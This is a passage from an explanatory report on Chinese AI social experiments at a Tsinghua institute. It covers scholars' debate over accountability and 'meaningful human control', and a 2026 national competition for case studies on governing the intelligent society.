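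Yu and Li's remedy is "meaningful human control", which means that people must understand a system well enough to direct it and must accept responsibility for what it does. In the care home, a nurse might receive the alerts, have the authority to overrule the system and know that residents' safety is her duty. But a nurse who has to watch a hundred rooms can't exercise that control and could become a scapegoat, so the remedy requires money and staff as well as rules.

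Marvin had raised a related concern at the Institute's own session in 2023. He compared zones in Japan, where the government suspends ordinary rules so that companies can test robots, with San Francisco, where residents have attacked robots in the streets. He said regulators were inventing the rules while companies were already running the tests, which he called "highly problematic".

Su's group is not known to have replied directly to Yu and Li. Su and Huang had already recommended informed consent and ethical review, which protect people before an experiment begins but do not settle who is accountable or must pay if it goes wrong. In the opening chapter of *智能社会研究*, Su and his co-authors accept that society may have to redefine the powers and responsibilities of people, organisations and AI systems as the systems become more autonomous, but they do not apply this to their own experiments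 there. Yu and Li's objection therefore stands, and it becomes more serious as the programme grows.

### Activity in 2026

The State Council has since called for further AI social experiments in its "AI+" policy, in which it also expects China to enter a new stage of the intelligent economy and society by 2035. Tsinghua University cited this policy in June 2026 when it announced a national competition for case studies on governing the intelligent society, with the Institute as one of four hosts. According to the notice, the Institute had more than 30 scholars, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students by then.

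Teams of up to four people could enter a case based on their own fieldwork. Suggested topics included digital addiction, the rights of platform workers and good practice at the experimental bases. The organisers limited AI-generated text to 10 per cent of an entry and required teams to mark it in red. They scheduled the final for 17 and 18 October at SPPM, whose case centre ran the competition, and offered 5,000 yuan for first prize. Some of the best cases may go into teaching materials for a planned textbook, *智能社会治理教程* (A Course in Intelligent Society Governance).

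The competition could give the Institute accounts of the programme by people who do not run it, which its own books lack. The organisers invite entries on risks as well as successes. But they also want to find model cases and present China's approach to the world, and two of the companies that supported the contest, Hangzhou City Brain and SenseTime, sell the kind of AI systems that entrants might examine.
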